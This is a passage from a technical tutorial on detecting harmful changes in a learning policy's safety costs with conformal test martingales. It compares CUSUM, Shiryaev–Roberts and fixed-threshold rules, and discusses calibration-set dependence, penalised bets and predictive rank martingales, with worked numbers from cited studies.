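Vovk and colleagues compared the three rules in a smaller version of their wine experiment. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 1,000 white wines for training, another 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines as the test stream. They ran the Simple Jumper over the calibration wines and then the red ones, and measured the delay as the number of red wines up to the alarm. The thresholds differed between the rules. The table gives the median delay, with the middle half of the delays in brackets.

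| Score | Fixed, $c=10^2$ | CUSUM, $c=10^4$ | Shiryaev–Roberts, $c=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 (26–32) | 29 (27–31) | 27 (25–29) |
| Neural network, signed error | 55 (44–72) | 55 (45–72) | 51 (42–67) |
| Random forest, signed error | 70 (56–87) | 68 (57–85) | 64 (52–80) |
| Nearest neighbour, signed error | 92 (69–138) | 93 (70–137) | 86 (65–126) |
| Support vector regression, signed error | 156 (100–294) | 156 (102–297) | 142 (94–270) |
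| Neural network, absolute error | 88 (62–143) | 88 (62–142) | 81 (58–130) |
| Nearest neighbour, absolute error | 192 (114–416) | 188 (115–412) | 172 (106–342) |
| Random forest, absolute error | 222 (131–538) | 221 (130–501) | 203 (119–450) |
| Support vector regression, absolute error | 720 (300–∞) | 721 (303–∞) | 562 (272–∞) |

The choice of score matters far more here than the choice of rule, altering the median by a factor of more than 20. Changing the rule alters it by a few wines in most rows and by 22% at most. With absolute errors from support vector regression as the score, at least a quarter of the simulations raised no alarm during the 1,000 red wines, whichever rule Vovk and colleagues applied. This happened because the red wines stopped looking unusual before enough evidence had accumulated.

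The same can happen with safety costs. In the running example, where the mean cost rises by one standard deviation, the Simple Jumper's bet on high p-values makes the capital grow by about 24% per episode just after the update. If the operator records only whether each episode's cost exceeded the bound, the growth falls to about 9%. Capital that starts at 1 then takes about 52 episodes to reach 100, instead of 22. If possible, an operator should therefore record how far each episode's cost was above or below the bound.

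The three rules have similar delays in the table because of the thresholds and the length of the quiet period, so the table doesn't show that they are equally fast in general. Over 1,000 white wines, the Simple Jumper typically falls by a factor of about 50, so the fixed rule then needs 5,000-fold growth to reach 100. CUSUM needs at most 10,000-fold growth. By then, 1,000 units have gone into the Shiryaev–Roberts pot, but most have shrunk. A rough calculation puts the pot's typical value at 250, so it needs 4,000-fold growth to reach a million. A longer quiet period would increase the growth the fixed rule needs without limit, but leave the other two figures almost unchanged.

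### Long quiet periods and the price of restarting

In the running example, the later the harmful update comes, the longer the fixed rule takes to detect it. These figures assume that the martingale grows by 24% per episode after the update, and they ignore the time the Simple Jumper needs to move its money into the right account. With a threshold of 100, the fixed rule takes about 22 episodes to raise an alarm if the update comes at the start of monitoring, 40 if it comes after 1,000 quiet episodes, and more than 200 if it comes after 10,000. CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 takes at most about 43 episodes in all three cases.

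Even with an ideal bet, the fixed rule's delay grows with the quiet period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse a tester who makes the ideal bet for a particular change in every episode, including those before the change. If the fixed rule has raised no false alarm and the quiet period is long, the delay will almost certainly exceed about 9% of that period. Restarting does not make up for an unsuitable bet. In another of their examples, the tester bets on high p-values but the change makes p-values cluster in the middle, so the bet loses money. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts then have delays at least proportional to the square root of the threshold.

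With restarting, false alarms keep coming. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new unit of money before every episode, so there are more and more chances for one of them to grow into a large sum by luck. An operator can limit this by raising the threshold over time. Vovk and colleagues simulated CUSUM on a million uniform p-values, again 100,000 times, with a threshold of $4t$ at episode $t$. Only 0.79% of the runs raised an alarm. They calculate that this rule becomes more sensitive than a fixed threshold of 100 after about 900 observations. At 100 episodes a day, a million episodes take 27 years, so the operator gets the benefit of restarting and still has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm over any realistic period.

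*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses another method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It divides one unit of starting capital among all possible start dates instead of adding a unit at each date, and the added detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the date of the change.

### Turning a tolerance into a threshold

The false-alarm rate is the reciprocal of the average run length. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) set the threshold at 1,000 to detect an improvement in the scoring margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team with, on average, no more than one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Their test concerned the average margin and did not assume exchangeability, but the threshold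 works the same way.

For an operator who runs 100 episodes a day, the guarantees give these thresholds:

| Tolerance | Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of any false alarm, ever | Fixed | 100 |
| One false alarm per 100 days on average | CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 10,000 |
| One false alarm per year on average | CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 36,500 |
| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days | CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 60,000 |

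The last line uses the bound $m/c$, with $m=3{,}000$ episodes.

If false alarms average one per 100 days and the waiting times vary as much as in the Shiryaev–Roberts simulation, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 days is about 60%, and the operator should expect about three in a year. A Shiryaev–Roberts alarm at 10,000 is therefore much weaker evidence of a change than a capital of 10,000 under the fixed rule, which an unchanged policy would reach with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

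For CUSUM, these thresholds are much higher than necessary. With a constant threshold of 400,000, CUSUM raised an alarm in only 0.82% of Vovk and colleagues' million-observation runs. If false alarms come at a steady rate, the average run length is about 120 million, or 300 times the guaranteed minimum. If a similar ratio holds at lower thresholds, CUSUM can achieve an average run length of 10,000 with a threshold of only 30 to 50 instead of 10,000. In the running example, a threshold of 40 would raise the alarm about 26 episodes sooner and avoid seven or eight breaches.

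An operator can check this extrapolation before deployment, without any safety data. The operator feeds the chosen betting strategy uniform random numbers in place of p-values from a growing reference, then counts the alarms. The result applies only to that strategy, so changing the jump rate or betting function requires a new simulation.

### Combining several monitors

An operator may want separate monitors for collisions, speeding and harsh braking, or several betting strategies for the same cost signal. The simplest method is to divide the error budget among the monitors. With a total budget of 1%, three fixed-threshold monitors can each have a threshold of 300. If collisions matter most, their monitor can instead have half the budget and a threshold of 200, while the other two each have a quarter and a threshold of 400. This works however strongly the monitors depend on each other, because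 the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. An operator who starts a new test for each policy version also needs a share of the budget for every version.

False-alarm frequencies also add across monitors. Three Shiryaev–Roberts monitors, each with a threshold of 30,000, together raise at most one false alarm per 10,000 episodes in the long run.

Dividing the budget costs little time. Tripling the threshold delays the alarm in the running example by about five episodes.

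Vovk and colleagues instead recommend retraining only when two of their three capitals have reached 100. If the data are exchangeable, the expected number of capitals that ever reach 100 is at most 0.03, so the probability that two do is at most half that, or 1.5%. The disadvantage for safety monitoring is that a change that shows up in only one monitor doesn't trigger an alarm. That may be acceptable when the monitors track three versions of the same predictor, but not when one tracks collisions and another tracks speeding.

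A third method is to average the capitals and apply one threshold to the average. If all the testers bet on the same p-values, the average is the capital of another fair game, so the usual threshold of 100 limits false alarms to 1%. This method raises an alarm at least as early as three separate monitors with thresholds of 300, because the average is at least 100 once any capital reaches 300. The average can also reach 100 sooner, for example when two capitals stand at 150. Shin and colleagues show that averages of statistics like Shiryaev–Roberts keep their run-length guarantee in the same way.

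Averaging capital across monitors with different costs is not safe. Choe and Ramdas explain that each conformal test martingale is a fair game only relative to the information in its own p-values. A collision monitor's p-values may carry information about the next speeding bet, so the average of the two capitals may not be a fair game. Even two tests on the same costs can have this problem if they break ties with different random numbers. Their correction, which shrinks a peak capital of $M$ to $\sqrt M-1$, makes averaging safe again but greatly raises the capital needed for an alarm. One monitor alone would have to reach about 90,000 to bring the average of three to 100, whereas 300 is enough with a divided budget. So the operator should average strategies that bet on the same p-values, and divide the budget between different costs.

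### Weighing a needless halt against unsafe episodes

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend controlling the probability of ever raising a false alarm when false alarms are unacceptable, and controlling the average run length when the operator can tolerate one occasionally. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the probability often delays detection. For a learning policy, that delay means more unsafe episodes, though a false alarm may halt the policy needlessly.

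In the running example, a harmful update raises the failure rate from 10% to 39%, so each episode of delay in detecting it adds 0.29 breaches on average. Doubling the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold halves the number of false alarms but adds about three episodes of delay, or roughly one extra breach per harmful update.

Suppose that a needless halt is as bad as ten breaches and that a harmful update comes once every 5,000 episodes. Raising the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 prevents one false alarm in every 20,000 episodes, which is equivalent to preventing ten breaches, but adds about four breaches across the four harmful updates in that period. Doubling the threshold again, to 40,000, still helps, because over 40,000 episodes it prevents the equivalent of ten breaches and adds about eight. Beyond that, the extra breaches outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. The best threshold is roughly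 proportional to the harm of a needless halt relative to a breach, and to the time between harmful updates.

The calculation depends on guesses about costs and frequencies, but mistakes in it don't do much harm. A threshold twice as high as it should be leads to about one extra breach per harmful update. The calculation assumes that the operator can add up breaches like money. If a single breach could kill someone, no threshold on this kind of test is low enough, and the operator needs a separate safeguard within each episode.

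The choice of rule depends as much on the response to an alarm as on the type of harm. If an alarm only prompts an engineer to look at recent episodes, one false alarm every 100 days is a small burden, and a restarting rule with a moderate threshold works well. If an alarm triggers an irreversible step, such as deleting the policy's learned parameters, the fixed rule is more appropriate because it limits the chance of ever doing so by mistake. The fixed rule also suits a policy version that will run for only a few hundred episodes, because the tester's capital has little time to shrink.

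An operator can run both rules on the same p-values. CUSUM could prompt an inspection, while a rollback would require either the engineer's confirmation or a capital of 100. Vovk and colleagues combine the rules in a similar way, with fixed thresholds to catch early changes and a restarting rule for later ones. In their version with CUSUM, each part has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm over the planned million observations, so the total chance is at most 3%.

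## Comparing new episodes with a fixed calibration set

A fixed calibration set avoids the dilution that weakens a growing one, but it makes the p-values dependent, so the Simple Jumper and similar bets lose their false-alarm guarantee. Two methods from 2026 restore a guarantee, one by applying a penalty to every bet and the other by calculating the exact odds that the dependence implies.

### How fast a growing reference loses the evidence

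Suppose that $n$ episodes ran before a change and $m$ have run since. Let $1/2+\Delta$ be the probability that a cost from after the change exceeds a cost from before it. In the running example, where the mean cost rises by one standard deviation, $\Delta$ is 0.26. The next cost exceeds each of the $n$ old costs with probability $1/2+\Delta$, but exceeds each of the $m$ recent ones with probability only 1/2. Averaging over the whole reference gives

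$$\mathbb{E}[P]-\frac12=\frac{n}{n+m+1}\,\Delta\approx\frac{n}{n+m}\,\Delta .$$

Here $n$ counts the calibration episodes and any monitored episodes before the change, so dilution is fastest when the change comes early.

The tester's profit falls even faster than this excess. A bet of $1+\lambda(p-0.5)$ adds about $\lambda\delta$ to the logarithm of the capital when the mean p-value is $0.5+\delta$, and loses about $\lambda^2/24$ to the p-value's random variation. The best choice is $\lambda=12\delta$, which yields $6\delta^2$ per episode. Over an unlimited future, the total is

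$$6\Delta^2\sum_{m\ge 0}\Big(\frac{n}{n+m}\Big)^2\approx 6n\Delta^2 .$$

The sum is finite, and half of it comes from the first $n$ episodes after the change. In the running example the limit is far above any reasonable threshold, so dilution does no harm. But if the mean cost rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation, $\Delta$ is 0.028. With the best bet and average luck, the capital then grows about 120-fold in total if there were 1,000 episodes before the change, but only about 11-fold if there were 500. With 500, a test with a threshold of 100 will usually miss the change, however long it runs.

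The first fix comes from Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), who begin *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* by demonstrating the dilution. They drew 100 reference values from a standard normal distribution, followed by 300 more from the same distribution and 2,000 with the mean raised by 1. With a growing reference set, the p-values jumped at the change and then fell back towards 0.5, whereas with a fixed set they stayed high.

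Dilution is milder while a policy is still drifting, because even the recent episodes in the reference come from earlier in the drift. Suppose the mean cost in the running example rises by one standard deviation in even steps over 10,000 episodes. By the end, the expected p-value is about 0.65 with a growing reference and 0.76 with a fixed one. The growing reference loses the rest of its signal only after the policy settles at its new, more dangerous level.

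### Why freezing the reference causes false alarms

Sampling error in the original calibration set can affect every later bet if we rank each new episode against that set and bet as before. If the set happened to be slightly milder than usual, all later episodes will tend to look slightly worse than usual, even if nothing has changed.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) describes the dependence precisely. Given the calibration set, the p-values of independent episodes are independent of one another but no longer uniform. Their mean differs from 0.5 by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12n}$, or about 0.009 for 1,000 calibration episodes. This difference is small, but testing more episodes does not reduce it. A tester who learns its direction can make the logarithm of the capital grow by about $1/(2n)$ per episode,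 so the capital reaches a threshold of 100 after roughly $9n$ episodes. With 1,000 calibration episodes and 100 new ones a day, that takes about three months.

Shaer and colleagues simulated this mistake 100 times for each of several reference set sizes, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate exceeded 5% even with large reference sets, and was highest with small ones. They had randomised the p-values so that each was uniform on its own, so the excess came only from the dependence between them.

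This error is easy to miss in testing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes 500 scores from harmless prompts and bets against later scores. It reports false-alarm rates of at most 1% for four classifiers, but describes its formal guarantee as nominal because it has no proof that covers repeated use of one reference set. Its no-change streams were drawn with replacement from the same 500 scores, so the reference had no sampling error relative to them and the check could not detect the problem. To check a frozen reference, an operator needs new episodes from the old policy.

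### A penalty on every bet

Shaer and colleagues allow for the sampling error by charging for it. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability that an unchanged policy's cost is at most $x$, and let $\hat F_0(x)$ be the share of calibration costs at or below $x$. The operator knows $\hat F_0$ but not $F$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about such estimates, limits the gap between the two. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is nowhere larger than

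$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 calibration episodes and $\delta=0.1$, this band has a half-width of 0.039. For 100 episodes it is 0.122.

The tester ranks each new cost with $\hat p_t=\hat F_0(C_t)$, chooses a bet $\eta_t$ between −1 and 1, and multiplies the capital by

$$1+\kappa\left[\eta_t\left(\hat p_t-\tfrac12\right)-|\eta_t|\,\epsilon\right],\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1/2+\epsilon}.$$

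The constant $\kappa$ keeps the payoff between 0 and 2. The last term in the brackets is the penalty, equal to the size of the bet times the half-width of the band. Liu and colleagues compare the penalty to a tax that the tester pays whether the bet wins or loses.

To see why this is valid, suppose nothing has changed, so that $F(C_t)$ is uniform with mean 1/2. If the band holds, $\hat p_t$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $F(C_t)$, so its mean is within $\epsilon$ of 1/2. A bet of size $|\eta_t|$ can therefore gain at most $|\eta_t|\epsilon$ on average from the sampling error, which the penalty fully offsets. On average, the tester's wealth may shrink but cannot grow, so Ville's inequality still applies. Shaer and colleagues call the resulting process a conditional conformal test martingale because its guarantee holds conditionally on the calibration set.

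Call a calibration set good if its band holds. Given a good set, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a threshold of $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A bad set can cause a false alarm with any probability up to 1, but at most a fraction $\delta$ of sets are bad. The overall chance is therefore at most

$$\alpha(1-\delta)+\delta=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the values in the synthetic experiments, this comes to 14.5%.

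The penalty also determines which changes the test can detect. Shaer and colleagues define the signal strength as the distance of the mean p-value from 1/2 after the change, minus the average half-width of the band. If this is positive and the change is present from the first monitored episode, the test raises an alarm with probability one. The expected delay is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha s}+\frac{1}{s^2},$$

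where $s$ is the signal strength. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for conformal test martingales. Unlike a growing reference, the penalised test keeps gaining at the same rate for as long as the change lasts.

In the running example, the signal strength is 0.26 − 0.039 = 0.22. With only 100 calibration episodes, it would fall to 0.14, and the factor $1/s^2$ would be about two and a half times as large. If the signal strength is negative, no constant bet makes the martingale grow in the long run. For normally distributed costs and $\delta=0.1$, this means that constant bets typically can't detect a rise in the mean of less than 0.14 standard deviations with 1,000 calibration episodes, or less than 0.44 with 100.

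The band is wider than this bet requires because it covers every point of the distribution at once, while the bet depends only on the average p-value. When $n$ is 1,000, a margin of 0.015 instead of 0.039 would hold for the average with about 90% probability. The full band makes sense for a tester who also wants to bet on other features of the distribution.

Shaer and colleagues choose the bets with the online Newton step, an algorithm that moves $\eta_t$ after each observation towards the value that would have earned more, with smaller moves as data accumulate. They set small bets to zero to avoid incurring the penalty when there is little to gain. In their synthetic tests with 1,000 reference values, the penalised test detected sudden and gradual shifts in the mean faster than a test with a growing reference did.

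They also tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and snow. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's output, which measures how undecided the classifier is. The penalised test detected the change faster than the growing reference when the reference set had at least 500 images. With 100 images it was not faster, and on the subtle "digital" corruptions it missed the change in 9 of 150 runs of 37,500 images, while the growing reference missed it in 4. These scores measure a classifier's confidence, so 500 is only a rough guide for safety costs.

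### The exact odds of the next rank

The second repair, from Kuang and Xia's *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), keeps the dependent ranks and calculates what the earlier ranks imply about the next one. It needs no confidence band.

The $n$ calibration costs divide the scale of possible costs into $n+1$ slots. Slot 1 lies below the smallest calibration cost and slot $n+1$ above the largest. Let $R_t$ be the slot of the $t$-th new cost, and let $N_{t-1,j}$ be the number of earlier new costs in slot $j$. If nothing has changed, then

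$$\Pr(R_t=j\mid R_1,\dots,R_{t-1})=\frac{1+N_{t-1,j}}{n+t}.$$

When sorted by size, the $n+t-1$ earlier costs, calibration and new, leave $n+t$ gaps, counting the two ends. Under exchangeability, the next cost is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. The $N_{t-1,j}$ earlier new costs in slot $j$ split that slot into $N_{t-1,j}+1$ gaps, so the next cost lands in slot $j$ with probability $(N_{t-1,j}+1)/(n+t)$.

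The $n$ calibration scores form $n+1$ slots, and the slot where a new episode's score falls determines its p-value. Gazin and colleagues proved that, under exchangeability, p-values with a shared calibration set follow Pólya's urn, which starts with one marble in each of $n+1$ colours and gains one of the drawn colour after each draw. Kuang and Xia use this result to build what they call a predictive rank martingale. Before each episode, the tester spreads the capital over the slots in proportions $q_{t,j}$ that add up to 1. The capital is then multiplied by the proportion on the slot where the score falls, divided by that slot's probability under the urn. If exchangeability holds, this factor has an expected value of 1, so the capital is a martingale. With a starting capital of 1, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets.

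Take three calibration costs, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and suppose every new cost is above 0.9. The tester always puts half the capital on the top slot and a sixth on each of the others:

| New episode | Probability of each lower slot | Probability of the top slot | Payoff | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 0.875 | 2.19 |

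Each high cost makes the next one less surprising, because it suggests that the three calibration costs were unusually low. By the fourth episode, the tester loses money even though the bet wins. A tester who wrongly treated the four slots as equally likely in every episode would double the capital each time.

The same contrast appears in the probability of a long run. Ten new costs in a row land in the top slot with probability

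$$\frac14\cdot\frac25\cdot\frac36\cdots\frac{10}{13}=\frac1{286},$$

whereas independent ranks would make it less than one in a million. So even a tester who put everything on the top slot would have a capital of only 286 after ten episodes.

With the bets Kuang and Xia use, dilution still occurs even though the calibration set is fixed, because the odds incorporate the new episodes. They prove that the tester's expected payoff after an immediate change shrinks by the factor $(n+1)/(n+t)$, almost exactly as it does with a growing reference.

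This fading also keeps false alarms rare. Without it, almost any error in the calibration set's mean p-value would eventually cause one. Suppose nothing has changed, but that error is $z$ standard deviations. By the same calculation as for a growing reference, the logarithm of the capital grows by at most about $z^2/2$ in total. To reach a threshold of 20 with average luck, the tester needs $z$ to be at least 2.4 or so in either direction, which happens with fewer than 2% of calibration sets.

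### Order and dispersion

With 1,000 calibration episodes there are 1,001 slots, too many for the tester to learn which have become more likely. Kuang and Xia therefore give each slot a score, using a function $h$ that they call a feature, and bet on whether the scores run above or below expectation. The capital is multiplied by $1+\lambda_t Z_t$, where

$$Z_t=h\!\left(\frac{R_t-1}{n}\right)-\text{its expected value under the urn's odds},$$

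and the online Newton step chooses $\lambda_t$. Any feature preserves the guarantee if the operator chooses it before seeing the calibration and monitoring data.

The order feature, $h(u)=u-1/2$, is positive for high ranks and negative for low ones, so it detects a general rise or fall in costs. With three calibration costs, the top slot scores 1/2. The expected score is 0 before the first new episode, 0.1 after one high cost and 0.17 after two. $Z_t$ is the score minus the expected score, so three high costs in a row give values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33.

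The dispersion feature, $h(u)=|2u-1|-1/2$, is positive when $u$ is near 0 or 1 and negative when $u$ is near 1/2, so it serves the same purpose as the second-degree bet of the Legendre Jumper. If the standard deviation of the costs doubles and nothing else changes, its expected score rises to about 0.20, while the order feature's stays at zero. The dispersion feature also responds to the rise in the mean in the running example, but about half as strongly as the order feature.

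Kuang and Xia tested three changes to a symmetric distribution that left its centre unchanged. One widened a normal distribution by half. The other two kept the variance constant but put more probability near the centre and in the far tails. Within 1,000 observations, the order feature, the penalised test and the growing reference detected almost nothing, while the dispersion feature detected the change in nearly every run.

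An operator can run a martingale on each of the two features and average their capital, since both bet on the same ranks. Averaging delays detection by at most the time the better martingale needs to double its capital.

### Fewer than 100 calibration episodes

A policy that updates every few hours may leave time for only a few dozen calibration episodes per version. Kuang and Xia tested calibration sets of about this size on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with 15 kinds of corruption, again using a classifier's entropy as the score. Each trial used 20, 30 or 50 clean images for calibration, followed by up to 5,000 corrupted ones. They also repeated the synthetic experiments of Shaer and colleagues. The table shows how many observations after the change each test needed to detect it in 80% of runs, at a threshold of 20.

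| Change | Calibration size | Order feature | Average of both features | Penalised bet | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 20 | 28 | 40 | not within 5,000 | 176 |
| Corrupted images | 30 | 23 | 28 | 3,757 | 61 |
| Corrupted images | 50 | 20 | 26 | 94 | 40 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 1,000 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Mean rises by 2 | 1,000 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Mean rises by 0.015 per observation | 1,000 | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

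The penalised bet performs poorly with small calibration sets because the band is wide. With $\delta=0.05$, the setting used for the images, the half-width is 0.30 for 20 calibration images, 0.25 for 30 and 0.19 for 50. With 20 images, the tester's wealth grows only if the corruption pushes the average p-value above 0.80 or below 0.20.

The gap between the order feature and the growing reference is harder to explain by dilution. With 1,000 reference values, 37 new observations reduce the excess by less than 4%. With 20 reference values, dilution is severe, but it affects the order feature by nearly the same factor. A more likely cause is the size of the bets. As Kuang and Xia describe the code, the growing-reference test could gain at most 25% per observation, compared with about 43% for the penalised bet and 50% for the order feature. The capital needs at least 14 observations to reach 20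 times its starting value at 25%, and at least 8 at 50%. Small bets hurt detection most when the calibration set is small, because the evidence is strongest in the first few observations and fades quickly.

So these experiments do not show that a growing reference is inherently slow. The Simple Jumper, which can gain up to 50% per episode, might close much of the gap, but neither paper tested it.

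### What the guarantee should cover

Kuang and Xia limit the chance of a false alarm averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But an operator has only one set, and would prefer a guarantee for that one. Shaer and colleagues limit the chance of a false alarm for each of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of sets, but the operator can't tell whether their own set is among them.

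No useful method can remove this exception without further assumptions. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps the false-alarm chance at or below $\alpha$ for every calibration set and every possible cost distribution, its chance of detecting any given real change is also at most $\alpha$. Suppose the calibration costs are all low and the new costs are all high. The old policy might have had high costs in nearly every episode, with a tiny chance of the low ones the operator recorded. The calibration set would then be a fluke, and the cost distribution would not have changed. A test that must limit false alarms even after such a fluke can raise an alarm on these new costs with probability at most $\alpha$.

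Kuang and Xia also give two examples in which the penalised test exceeds its nominal level. The first uses five calibration values, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\delta=0.9$, and has a false-alarm chance of at least 1.22%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because $\alpha$ is not the overall level and the guarantee permits an overall chance of up to 90% with those settings.

The second example matters more in practice. It uses zeros and ones drawn with equal probability, 1,000 for calibration and 200 for monitoring, with no change in distribution. The penalised test raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, while the order feature did so in 3.4%. The penalised test fails because of ties. Shaer and colleagues state their theorem for any distribution, but the proof needs a continuous one. Here $\hat F_0$ is 1 for a one and about 0.5 for a zero, so its average is about 0.75, while the test assumes 0.5.

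Safety costs often have such ties, since most episodes of a good policy may have a cost of exactly zero. If 90% of episodes do, the average of $\hat p_t$ is about 0.9 even without any change. Breaking ties at random solves the problem, and Kuang and Xia do this for their own ranks.

The penalised test is conservative with continuous data. For each of several calibration sizes, Kuang and Xia ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 normally distributed observations without a change, and no method's false alarm rate exceeded 5%. An operator who wants a proven overall limit of 5% can divide that 5% between the two sources of error. With $\delta=0.025$, the threshold rises from 20 to 39, and the half-width for 1,000 calibration episodes rises from 0.039 to 0.047. In the running example, this delays the alarm by only a few episodes.

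The conditional guarantee is most valuable when many monitors share one calibration set. Suppose an operator monitors 100 robots separately against the same 1,000 episodes. A 5% guarantee averaged over calibration sets limits the expected number of false alarms to five, but most sets may produce few false alarms while an unlucky one produces dozens. The penalised test with $\delta=0.1$ gives the operator at least a 90% chance of having a set for which the expected number is at most five.

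### A ceiling that waiting cannot raise

The calibration set limits detection in a more basic way. Kuang and Xia consider any test whose overall chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for every cost distribution. Even if such a test monitors a changed policy forever, its chance of detecting the change is limited by how well the old and new distributions can be distinguished using $n$ calibration episodes.

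The reason is that an endless stream of new episodes reveals the new distribution completely but adds nothing about the old one. The operator still has to decide whether the calibration episodes could have come from the new distribution too, and has only $n$ observations to decide it with. For normally distributed costs whose mean moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, the ceiling is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right),$$

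where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 50 calibration episodes, a rise of 0.3 and $\alpha=0.05$, this gives $\Phi(2.12-1.64)$, or about 68%. In at least 32% of cases, the test never detects the change. At $\alpha=0.01$, the ceiling drops to 42%. For $\alpha=0.05$, it takes these values:

| Rise in mean cost (standard deviations) | 50 calibration episodes | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
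| 0.1 | 17% | 41% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A rise of 0.3 standard deviations is not harmless. It increases the share of episodes above the 90% bound from 10% to about 16%.

Shaer and colleagues' theorem guarantees detection only when the signal strength is positive, so it doesn't contradict this ceiling. With 50 calibration episodes and $\delta=0.1$, the half-width of the band is 0.17, but a rise of 0.3 moves the average p-value by only 0.08, so the condition fails for almost every calibration set.

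The ceiling assumes that the change comes immediately after calibration. If the old policy runs for another 200 episodes first, those episodes also provide information about its costs, and the ceiling rises to its value for 250 episodes. A growing reference and the urn's odds both use this information, but the penalised test does not. After the change, the only way to learn more about the old policy is to keep running it. The frozen copy that helps separate policy changes from environmental ones can also do this, because each episode it runs adds to the sample of old costs as long as the environment stays the same.

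## Detecting a change after a long stable period

A harmful update may come after thousands of uneventful episodes. Shaer and colleagues' bet uses a fixed calibration set and includes a penalty for that set's sampling error. Its detection delay is proven only for changes present from the first monitored episode. Liu and colleagues found that this delay grows steeply as the stable period before the change lengthens. In October 2026 they proposed a replacement whose delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length.

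### Why a constant bet falls behind

Suppose a tester in the running example makes the same penalised bet in every episode, with $\eta=1/2$, so the capital grows when costs are high. With 1,000 calibration episodes and $\delta=0.1$, each quiet episode typically shrinks the capital by about 7%. About half of this loss comes from the penalty, and the rest occurs because gains and losses multiply. Once the mean cost has risen by one standard deviation, the capital grows by about 18% per episode. The tester needs about 460 episodes after the change to recover the losses from 1,000 quiet ones. A smaller bet loses less but also earns less, and even a tiny bet needs about 175 episodes to recover.

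Liu and colleagues prove that no constant bet escapes this. Let $\ell$ be the average half-width of the confidence band minus the calibration set's error in the mean p-value, and let $s$ be the signal strength after the change. If the band holds and the quiet period lasts $T$ episodes, the expected delay of a constant bet is at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\ell}{s}\,T .$$

Shaer and colleagues adjust their bet over time with the online Newton step, but that algorithm's guarantee is only relative to the best constant bet in hindsight, which is a poor standard after a long stable period.

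The delays that Liu and colleagues measured came from the learning algorithm rather than from lost capital, so the theorem does not explain them. The earlier method sets small bets to zero, so it lost little before the change, and its median capital at the change was still more than a third of its starting value. But the learning algorithm's steps shrink as observations accumulate, and after 4,000 quiet episodes it takes many bad ones to move the bet away from zero. Kuang and Xia use the same algorithm, so their tests may slow down too, although they prove a delay bound for late changes when the calibration set is large enough.

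### Cash and two risky assets

The penalty depends on the absolute size of the bet, so it has a kink at zero, which is awkward for an algorithm that follows slopes. Shaer and colleagues handled this with a smoothing constant, a cut-off for small bets and a warm-up period, all of which the operator has to set. Liu and colleagues avoid these settings by treating the bet as an investment in three assets:

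- Cash always pays 1.
- The up asset pays $1+\kappa(\hat p_t-\tfrac12-\epsilon)$.
- The down asset pays $1+\kappa(\tfrac12-\hat p_t-\epsilon)$.

A bet of $\eta=0.4$ is the same as keeping 60% of the capital in cash and putting 40% in the up asset. In the running example, a p-value of 0.9 makes the up asset pay 1.67, so the portfolio pays 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.67 = 1.27, the same as the penalised bet. At a p-value of 0.5, both risky assets pay 0.93, because the penalty applies whichever way the tester bets.

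The portfolio's payoff is linear in the three fractions, so methods from investment theory apply. One is the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991. It divides the money among all fixed mixes of the assets and lets each mix reinvest its own gains, so successful mixes come to hold most of the money. It has no step size to tune, and after $m$ episodes it has at least $1/(2m+1)$ of what the best fixed mix would have, whatever the p-values were.

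A universal portfolio usually holds some of both risky assets, so it incurs the penalty twice, even though the bets partly cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore use the portfolio only to choose the net bet, and compute the capital with the original payoff, which is never lower than the portfolio's. In their synthetic experiments, this raised the alarm a median of three episodes earlier.

### A new portfolio at every episode

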